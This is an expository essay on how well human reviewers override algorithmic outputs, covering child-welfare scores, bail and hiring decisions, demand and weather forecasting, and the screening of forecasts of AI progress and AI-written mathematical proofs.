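The program changed which cases workers investigated. After its introduction, the share investigated rose from 65% to 77% for cases whose corrected score called for the mandatory label, and fell from 61% to 49% for other cases. This is surprising because most cases that should have had the label lacked it. Fogliato and colleagues point out that these cases usually still had fairly high displayed scores. They also suggest the program may have led workers to pay more attention to family history when they read the records themselves.

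De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that experience might have helped workers compensate for faulty scores, since many had learned to interpret the raw records before the program existed. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, who had worked at the hotline before and after the program was introduced, with 16 junior workers who started later and 49 temporary workers. In cases without the mandatory label, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when the same displayed score was correct. The junior workers followed the score slightly more closely, at 1.1 percentage points of probability per point of score, but compensated for the fault just as well. Workers may have learned enough from hearing the call and reading the records to compensate without long experience.

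None of the groups compensated nearly as much for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that workers worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating a family unnecessarily. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern when officials made arithmetic mistakes in recommended sentences. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), whom Fogliato and colleagues cite, found that judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offense was mistakenly low, but tended to discount mistakenly high ones. In both places, reviewers were more likely to let an error stand if it made the outcome they wanted to avoid less likely.

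Workers who compensate for a faulty program may still be no more accurate than a working one. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with what the program would have decided alone, using scores recalculated without the fault. Their first analysis found that the program alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county sent them better data, the figures were 48.4% for the program and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. They add that an investigation can affect the outcome the program is meant to predict, and that the workers did not agree with the program's measure of success.

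### Caseworkers discussing a score

Decision records do not show why people overrode a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The teams read the family's history and the new report, then made an initial decision. Some teams, chosen at random, then looked at a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. A program calculated the score from past child-welfare and benefits records, without using the new report.

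The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Ignoring a score is reasonable if it would barely change the odds, but some middle scores indicated a low risk of removal. The screen also displayed the removal rate for each score, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The caseworkers never discussed these percentages. One team that could not decide about a family dismissed a score of 8, ignoring evidence that removal was unlikely.

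When a score agreed with their decision, the caseworkers accepted it and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. When it disagreed, the caseworkers looked for faults in the program and usually kept their decision. They gave three kinds of reasons:

- The program relied too much on history. In one case a child had been injured in a fight with their mother, and a caseworker guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had had no earlier cases.
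- It gave too much weight to particular risk factors. One team thought a score was high "probably because of the alcohol", although the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- It lacked context, such as whether a social worker was already helping the family or whether the person making the report was in a custody dispute with a parent.

Some of these reasons were good. The program had no information about a new injury or a custody dispute, so considering them did not count anything twice. The agency in *Better Together?* deliberately divided the information in this way. But when a team closed a case with a score of 19 because the earlier problems were "from the past", it was adjusting for something the score already included. The caseworkers were also guessing at how the program worked. They often expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, though the program had no data on such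 records.

The caseworkers changed only two decisions because of a score. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse but reconsidered its doubts about a child's cuts after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an earlier report about the same child. Across all the referrals, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions.

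The study did not follow what happened to the children, so we can't tell whether the caseworkers were right to keep their decisions. But questioning only the scores they disagreed with was a mistake either way, because if a score of 19 is unreliable for being based on history, so is a score of 2 that supports closing the case.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence against overrides. It covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

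Defendants were assigned to judges largely by chance, and Angelova and colleagues used this to deal with the missing outcomes. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been rearrested if all of them had been released. No judge released everyone in this group, but some released nearly all and others released fewer. The researchers compared the judges' release rates for the group with the misconduct rates among those they released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They could then compare the resulting estimate with the judge's actual results. Because the judge and the algorithm release the same share of defendants in this comparison, a judge does not look worse merely for being more lenient.

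Angelova and colleagues could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. If they had assumed only that these defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Their narrower estimate assumes that they extended the trend correctly and that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, which is the only aim the law there allows. They got similar results when they extended the trend in other ways and used other definitions of misconduct.

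They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors the algorithm used. The difference seems to lie in how they used other information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness and the pretrial officer's notes. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on facts that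 predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and their accuracy did not improve.

A court could not easily find its best judges and let only them override. The best judges had about as many years of experience as the others, though fewer had worked in law enforcement, and most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

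Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation to the judge. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who could, for example, expect less blame for releasing someone on an algorithm's advice. Similarly, a team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision because of the score. If officials override only when they are willing to take the blame, their override rate is a poor measure of how many outputs they find implausible.

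### Hiring managers and clinicians

Overrides also did badly in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An earlier draft of the paper reports that the test increased new employees' tenure by about 15%. Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average than managers with similar applicants who overruled it less often. The firms could not observe how rejected applicants would have performed, but comparing managers with similar applicants partly avoids that problem. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, rather than because they know something useful about the applicant.

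Psychologists had found much the same thing decades earlier. In 1954, Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and clinicians in 6–16%. The clinicians' experience made little difference.

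One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a clinician may weigh them differently from one day to the next. More information did not necessarily help clinicians. Grove and colleagues found that they did worse relative to formulas when the data included a clinical interview, which people might expect to be their strength.

Most of these studies compared a clinician alone with a formula alone, so they do not directly test overrides. They leave open whether clinicians who are usually less accurate than a formula can still spot its occasional large errors. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make too many exceptions, and that their wrong changes outnumber the right ones.

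### When an override helps

The workers in the hotline study had to deal with a program whose inputs were often wrong, while the judges in the bail study had to improve on an algorithm that was working as designed. A person who can handle faulty inputs could easily fail to improve on a working algorithm.

| Setting | State of the system | What reviewers knew that it did not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
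| Allegheny hotline | Many inputs wrong | The call and the correct family records | Decisions followed the corrected scores more closely than the displayed ones |
| Douglas County | Working, but without the new report | The new report and the family's circumstances | Decisions rarely changed; outcomes unknown |
| Bail | Working | Details in the written report | About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |
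| Hiring | Working | Managers' own impressions of applicants | Managers who overruled more made worse hires |

Reviewers are most likely to improve a decision when the system's inputs are wrong or incomplete and they have the missing facts from elsewhere. If they only reweigh facts that the system already used, they will usually do worse than the system, because a formula is better at weighing. Having other facts is not enough, though. In the bail study, most of the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but they treated weak evidence as if it were a broken-leg cue.

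How useful it is to let people override a system therefore depends partly on how often the system breaks. Suppose that an override improves the decision 80% of the time when the inputs are wrong, but only 40% of the time when they are right, and makes it worse by the same amount the rest of the time. Overrides will then do more good than harm only if the inputs are wrong in more than a quarter of the overridden cases. In Allegheny County, more than three-quarters of the displayed scores were wrong, at least slightly. Overrides would be much less useful with a program that reads its inputs correctly in 99% of cases, unless reviewers can tell which cases are in the other 1%.

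An agency could learn more from overrides by asking reviewers to name the fact behind each one and checking whether the system already had it. For example, a hotline worker might write that a family had six earlier reports. If the program's log showed none, the agency would have found the fault from that single case. Instead, the fault remained for two and a half years while workers made good decisions despite it.

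## Forecasters who adjust or distrust model forecasts

Forecasting offers the clearest test of overrides, because a company can record the software's forecast and the planner's change, then compare both with actual sales. A food company learns how many jars of sauce it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast, whereas a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done outside. Sales are still an imperfect measure, because a company that forecasts too low may run out of stock and sell less than customers wanted, which makes the low forecast look better than it was.

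### Sales forecasts at four companies

Many companies use software that forecasts demand for each product from its past sales. Planners then adjust some of the forecasts, supposedly to allow for events the software does not account for, such as a coming promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

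*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a food manufacturer whose planners changed 91% of the software's forecasts, and a drug company that held 17 review meetings a month, which took up about 80 hours of managers' time. Some changes reflected real news, while others were closer to plausibility checks, in which a planner felt that a number did not look right. Many were so small that the planners seemed to be making them to show that they were doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on, then approve the later ones with little scrutiny as they tire.

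At the fourth company, a retailer, the average error rose from 32% to 65% when planners raised a forecast. They were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, which is more than the shops would probably sell. Even clear instructions may not prevent this confusion. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites experiments in which people let stock targets influence their forecasts even though the experimenters had told them to predict the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy.

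### Forecast value added

*Forecast value added* is how much one step in the forecasting process reduces the error. Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, explains that companies compare the adjusted forecast with the software's forecast and with a naive forecast, which serves as a placebo. The simplest naive forecast is that next month's sales will equal this month's.

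Suppose a company sold 540 units this month. The software forecasts 600 for next month, a planner raises that to 650, and the company sells 580. A naive forecast, which repeats this month's sales, is wrong by 40 units, the software's forecast by 20 and the planner's by 70. The software has reduced the error by 20 units, and the planner has increased it by 50. Companies usually express errors as a percentage of actual sales so that they can average them across products with high and low sales.

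*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reports such averages for what appear to be the same companies. The table covers the three manufacturers but not the retailer.

| What the planners did | Number of forecasts | Naive error | Software's error | Final error | Value added by planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% | −10.5 points |
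| Lowered the forecast | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% | +20.3 points |
| Left it alone | 3,174 | 37.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% | 0 |

The average gain over all the forecasts that planners changed is 3.6 percentage points, as Fildes and Goodwin also report. They add that the gain would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes, but that seems to be the average for the lowered forecasts alone. If the raised forecasts had stayed at the software's figure, the average gain over both groups would have been about nine points, more than twice what the planners achieved.

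The averages make upward changes look worse than they usually were. The median error of the raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so most of the harm to average accuracy came from a minority of very bad changes. The way companies measure errors also counts against upward changes, because a forecast can be 300% too high but can't be more than 100% too low.

The software was also weak. Before adjustment, the forecasts that planners lowered were less accurate on average than repeating the last month's sales. Fildes and colleagues note that the companies had not tuned their software properly. Some of the planners' success therefore came from correcting errors that better software would not have made.

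### Why large downward changes help

Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, measure an adjustment by comparing it with the change that would have made the forecast perfect:

*r* = (planner's forecast − software's forecast) / (actual sales − software's forecast)

The planner's error is then |1 − *r*| times the software's error. A perfect change has an *r* of 1, and any change with an *r* between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. For example, if the software forecasts 600 and the company sells 500, any final forecast between 400 and 600 is better. A change in the right direction helps even if it is too small, but any change in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse. In the earlier example, the planner added 50 units when the forecast needed to fall by 20, so *r* was −2.5 and the planner's error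 was 3.5 times the software's.

At the three manufacturers, 47% of downward changes were in the right direction but too small, compared with 34% of upward changes. A further 28% of downward changes and 34% of upward changes were in the wrong direction. Planners were thus more cautious when they lowered a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to optimism encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They found no evidence for another explanation, that promotions took effect later than the planners expected. Planners may also have feared running out of stock, since one of the manufacturers preferred to forecast too high.

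Large changes help more because planners usually have better reasons for them. Fildes and Goodwin argue that planners need courage to make a large change, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. A planner will still make one after hearing that a big customer is leaving, but will make only a small change if a number just looks a little high. The direction of the changes supports this explanation. Among the larger half of changes, 74% of upward ones and 79% of downward ones were in the right direction. Among the smaller half, 55% of upward changes were in the right direction, which is little better than chance, and 63% of downward ones were.

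A planner can be right to raise a forecast but raise it too far. If a promotion will increase sales by 10% and the planner adds 50%, the error is four times what it would have been without the adjustment. Planners can overshoot by any amount when they raise a forecast, but they cannot lower one below zero.

Banning small changes to software forecasts can increase their average error. Fildes and colleagues simulated such a ban in their 2006 paper by undoing the smaller half of the changes in a set of forecasts kept for testing. For the manufacturers' lowered forecasts, the average error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%, because many of the small changes had been slight improvements. For raised forecasts, it rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, though the median fell. A formula that corrected the planners' usual mistakes worked better, reducing the average error of the raised forecasts to 32.9%. But the software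 alone had an average error of 32.3%, so by that measure the planners' upward changes did not improve on it even after correction.

Later data is less favorable to planners. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward adjustments usually improved it, especially large ones. Results varied greatly between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues cite a range from 16.5% to 84.4%, presumably the share of products for which adjustments improved accuracy.

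In the pooled study, Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence for the usual justification for adjustments, which is that planners make good use of relevant information the software lacks. Instead, planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. Baker found in a thesis on business forecasting that people often change forecasts to match the company's financial goals, which makes the forecasts less accurate.

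### Planners and AI forecasts

Newer software already uses much of the information that planners used to add. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a 2022 study of 30 million AI forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of the changes helped. They tended to overcompensate for weather and discounts, which the system had already taken into account. When planners had information that was unavailable to the system, such as news of a local event or a competitor's plans, their changes had a more than 70% chance of helping.

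The name of a system can affect how much people change its forecasts. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. People made larger adjustments after an AI system's errors than after equally large errors by a traditional system. McKinley and colleagues think people expect more from AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. The planners made smaller adjustments as the system improved, so they were also responding to its actual performance.

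Companies may forecast more accurately if they limit where people can intervene. *Human Machine Teaming for Intelligent Demand Planning* (2020), an MIT thesis, describes an experiment in which a company randomly assigned products to a new AI-assisted process or to a control group. A version of the process with limited human intervention was the most accurate, and a version that let planners override every step was less accurate.

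### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters have better conditions for learning than sales planners do, because they forecast the same quantities every day and soon find out whether they were right. They also look at several models, so they choose and combine forecasts as well as override them.

Forecasters clearly improved on the models for a long time. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues reviewed two decades of forecasts by a US government center. They scored rain forecasts by dividing the area where forecasters correctly predicted at least an inch of rain in a day by the total area where forecasters predicted that much or that much fell. For the next day's rain, the forecasters scored 20–40% higher than two American models and 5–15% higher than the leading European one. At the rate models were then improving,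 the American global model would have needed about 13 years to catch up.

As with sales forecasts, forecasters generally improved the forecast most when they made large changes. They greatly improved temperature forecasts when they changed the model-based figure by at least 8°F (4.4°C). For extreme rainfall of three inches or more in a day, they did much better than some models on the next day's forecast, but had no significant advantage by the third day.

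Some of the forecasters' advantage came from newer observations, because they issued their forecasts three to seven hours after the models' results arrived. Novak and colleagues also compared the forecasters with a computer-made blend of many model runs, which corrected the models' usual errors and came out only an hour before the human forecast. The forecasters did not beat this blend for rain or the best corrected blend for temperature. This suggests that much of their skill lay in combining models and allowing for the models' known faults, which software can also do.

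AI models have since overtaken forecasters on at least one important task, predicting where hurricanes will go. The US National Hurricane Center first used such models in its daily work in 2025. Its *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks in 2025 beat nearly every model, including the usually reliable averages of several models. But Google DeepMind's model was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and in the eastern Pacific it did especially well from 48 to 120 hours ahead.

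The results for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, were similar. NOAA, the Hurricane Center's parent agency, reports that the official track forecast beat nearly all the models, while DeepMind's was as good or slightly better. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were more accurate than the official forecasts and those of all other public models in 2026, up to September 6.

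Forecasters could have matched the accuracy of DeepMind's tracks by copying them whenever they arrived in time. But in 2025 they had no experience of using the model in an earlier season to suggest that it would be the best, and forecasts from some of the new AI models did not arrive reliably. After two seasons of good results, they have much less reason to depart from DeepMind's track without specific evidence.

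In 2025 the Hurricane Center's forecasters predicted rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen sharply within about a day, better than the models did. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European center's AI model predicted storm tracks better than its conventional one but showed no skill at predicting strength. A model with no skill does no better than a simple formula based on past storms and the current storm's recent behavior. A forecaster who trusted the AI model's wind speeds because its tracks were accurate would have made a serious mistake.

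### The outside view

Planners who raise a forecast too far have often thought hard about one promotion and too little about how earlier promotions turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called reasoning from the details of a case the *inside view*. Someone taking the *outside view* starts from what usually happened in a reference class of similar cases.

Kahneman's own example was a team writing a school textbook in Israel. The members estimated that they would finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked one of them, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he too estimated about two years, but had not thought to use it. The team carried on and needed eight more years.

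Suppose a sales planner expects a promotion to double sales, but the last 20 similar promotions raised sales by 30% on average. To take the outside view, the planner should start from 30% and move away from it only for specific reasons, such as a much larger discount than usual. Fildes and Goodwin recommend software that shows planners comparable past promotions. At the companies they studied, planners tended to focus on the latest sales movements and ignore older data.

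The best evidence that people can learn this habit comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a country's leader losing office by a certain date. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a short training course. The course covered skills such as looking for comparison classes and base rates.

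Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that the training, which took less than an hour, improved accuracy by 6–11% in each of four years. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is based on the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). A forecast of 70% would have an error of 0.09 if the event happened and 0.49 if it did not. The course also taught people to average several estimates and to watch for common biases, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from base rates. The questions also suited the outside view, because most covered only a few months, and governments and borders usually stay in place that long.

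### Forecasts of AI progress

The tournament's most accurate participants became known as *superforecasters*. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of later predictions about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

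The forecasters had no model prediction to accept or reject, so their forecasts were not overrides. The forecasts test the habit of judging by base rates, which reviewers rely on when they reject an output because what it describes rarely happens.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
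| Most forecasters on the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI researchers on when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 | September 2026 |

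Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests. The 2054 prediction is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, and AI solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, less than two years after the survey.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his own forecasts. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also thought of progress in percentage points when he should have thought in ratios. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period and keeps doubling, it will reach 16% after two more periods. A forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points per period will predict only 8%.

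The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, surprised forecasters even more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the announcement in November 2026, the forecast on Metaculus was for a solution in 2035. In July it had been for the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many users do not update their old forecasts, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but not close to 2026. The AI model Claude, which had helped to find the proof, gave a 0.05% chance of a solution within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

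Claude's estimate is close to a simple base rate. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has not happened in *n* years, the chance of it happening in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so after 167 years without a proof, the chance of one was about 0.6% a year, or 0.06% for 40 days. This calculation treats 2026 like any other year since 1859, although for most of that time no computer could have helped with the proof.

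A forecaster could instead have based an estimate on AI's recent record. Six Millennium Prize problems were open at the start of September 2026, and AI solved one within 11 weeks. At that rate, it had about a 9% chance of solving any particular one in 40 days. This estimate is surely too high, because it rests on a single success and starts counting just before it. But even a tenth of it would have exceeded Claude's limit of 0.5%.

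Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence that someone might already have found a proof. People seldom ask whether a 167-year-old problem will be solved in the next 40 days unless they have a reason to.

### Whether base rates or the choice of class failed

A defender of base rates could say these forecasters chose the wrong reference class. Those who expected the recent trend in AI to continue were also reasoning from past cases, and they did well. Todd names *AI 2027*, a scenario many people considered extreme, as one of the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. This defense is fair but easy to make in hindsight, because some reference class will fit almost any outcome. In early 2025, a forecaster could also have cited the many technologies whose rapid growth slowed.

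The five failed forecasts also provide less evidence about the outside view than five independent tests would. Progress in mathematics, programming and revenue depended largely on whether the faster trend would last, so forecasters who got that question wrong would get most of the others wrong too.

Some forecasts for a single year were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey of forecasts for several AI tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The worst miss was on Cybench, a computer security test, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%.

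Base rates also worked better for the economy, which changes more slowly than AI. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd finds none so far. Bold claims about AI have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true. One of the failures was a prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. But the site chooses the most publicized predictions, which are probably worse than average, and a prediction that missed its deadline may still come true later. Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

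People can also react too strongly after a surprise. When the Riemann proof appeared, a prediction market's implied chance of a solution to P versus NP, another Millennium Prize problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought the old price had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

Forecasters who track how their forecasts turn out can notice a bad reference class before a shock like the Riemann proof. When outcomes repeatedly exceed their forecasts, an outdated base rate becomes a more likely explanation than chance. Todd had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate after that.

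## How mathematicians and scientists screen results produced by AI

Reading a claimed proof can take weeks, and most claims to have solved a famous problem are wrong. Mathematicians therefore start with plausibility checks to decide whether a proof is worth reading. Some of those checks no longer work on proofs written by AI.

### Aaronson's ten signs

In January 2008 several people asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about a preprint that claimed a fast method for graph isomorphism, the problem of telling whether two networks have the same structure. He had not read it and replied that it had not crossed his "plausibility threshold". Three commenters said the paper looked good, but its author later retracted the claim. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* then explained how to decide within ten minutes whether such a paper is worth reading. Screening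 saves a reader from spending a lifetime correcting cranks, but if it is too strict it may turn away another Ramanujan.

Five of the signs rest mainly on structural priors. The authors may have misunderstood the question (sign 2). Their argument may prove too much (sign 3), as when a proof that one problem is hard would work equally well for a problem known to be easy. A theorem may already rule out their approach (sign 4). They may claim a proof in the abstract but say in the conclusion only that the method "seems to work" (sign 5), which is an internal inconsistency. Their techniques may also be too weak for the problem (sign 10). Aaronson compares this to a friend who blindfolds you in Boston, drives you around for twenty minutes and says you are in Beijing, when the Chinese signs you see probably mean you are in Chinatown.

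Signs 6 and 7 rely on base rates. A paper that manipulates formulas without a new idea is probably wrong, because if that were enough, someone would almost certainly have solved the problem already. A paper that ignores earlier work is suspect because past breakthroughs nearly always built on earlier work. The other three signs are surface cues: the paper isn't written in TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics (sign 1), it spends pages on textbook material (sign 8), or it dwells on the deep implications of its result (sign 9). Aaronson says the TeX test catches at least 60% of wrong papers, but he doesn't say how he counted, and he names two researchers whose breakthrough papers fail it.

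Aaronson treats the signs only as warnings, since a paper can show several and be right, or show none and be wrong. Applying them also takes judgment. One commenter objected that a celebrated 2002 paper on a fast way to recognize prime numbers showed signs 6, 7 and 10. Aaronson disagreed because he saw a big new idea in the paper and a good reason why nobody had thought of it before.

The most powerful check applies only to claimed proofs that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. Aaronson's *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* recommends asking why the argument fails for 2SAT, which resembles the hard problems but which computers can solve quickly. If the author cannot say, the argument probably "proves" that 2SAT is hard too, which is false. Aaronson was fairly sure that this question had refuted every attempt he had seen. When the researcher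 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof in 2010, Aaronson bet $200,000 against it, and it turned out to be fatally flawed.

*Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011), on the Experimental Mathematics blog, suggests that when someone unlikely to have solved a major problem announces a proof, readers should start by giving it "at best a 5% chance" of being right. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. If a warning sign is five times as common in wrong papers as in correct ones, finding it lowers those odds to 1 to 95, or about a 1% chance. The 5% is a rule of thumb, not a measured rate, and it depends on what makes a source unlikely to have solved the problem. In 2010, Aaronson advised ignoring the author's credentials, because relying on them has led mathematicians to catastrophic mistakes.

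### Why the writing stopped helping

Surface cues such as bad writing used to help identify bad mathematics, because the same ignorance caused both. In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasize the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". He said AI systems are better at sounding right than at being right, so their answers always look convincing. Good writing is now almost no evidence that a result is correct, because its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

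The *First Proof* trial that month showed how hard checking had become. Mohammed Abouzaid, Martin Hairer, Lauren Williams and eight other mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research. They had short proofs but had not published them, so no AI system could have learned the answers in training. They posted the encrypted proofs and released the key about a week later.

OpenAI initially thought six of its system's answers were probably right. It dropped one after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, which left five. Google DeepMind's system answered only six of the questions. Most of the experts Google consulted judged each of the six correct, but they disagreed about one. The organizers' proofs did not settle such cases, because an AI's proof could differ from theirs and still be valid. Someone had to check each step, and few people knew any one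 of the subjects well enough to do so.

A correct AI proof can also be badly written, so poor writing is not a reliable sign of an error. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The paper also cited earlier work without discussing why it could be used despite known impossibility results.

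That complaint closely resembles sign 4, yet the proof came with code that a computer had checked. The sign combines an apparent conflict with a theorem and a failure to mention that theorem. A correct proof cannot contradict a theorem, whether a person or an AI wrote it, but it can fail to mention the theorem. Human experts usually mention it because they know readers will ask, so silence used to be a good clue that the author did not know of it.

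### The Riemann proof against the list

The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If this is true, the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they would be by chance. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

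On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, but no paper. The table shows how Aaronson's signs apply to the material available to readers that day.

| Sign | Kind of check | What the reader would have found | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
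| 1. No TeX | Surface cue | No paper, only code | Yes |
| 2. Misunderstands the question | Structural prior | The code proves a standard version of the hypothesis | No |
| 3. Proves too much | Structural prior | It also proves a more general hypothesis, but Alpöge discusses this and nobody knows it to be false | No |
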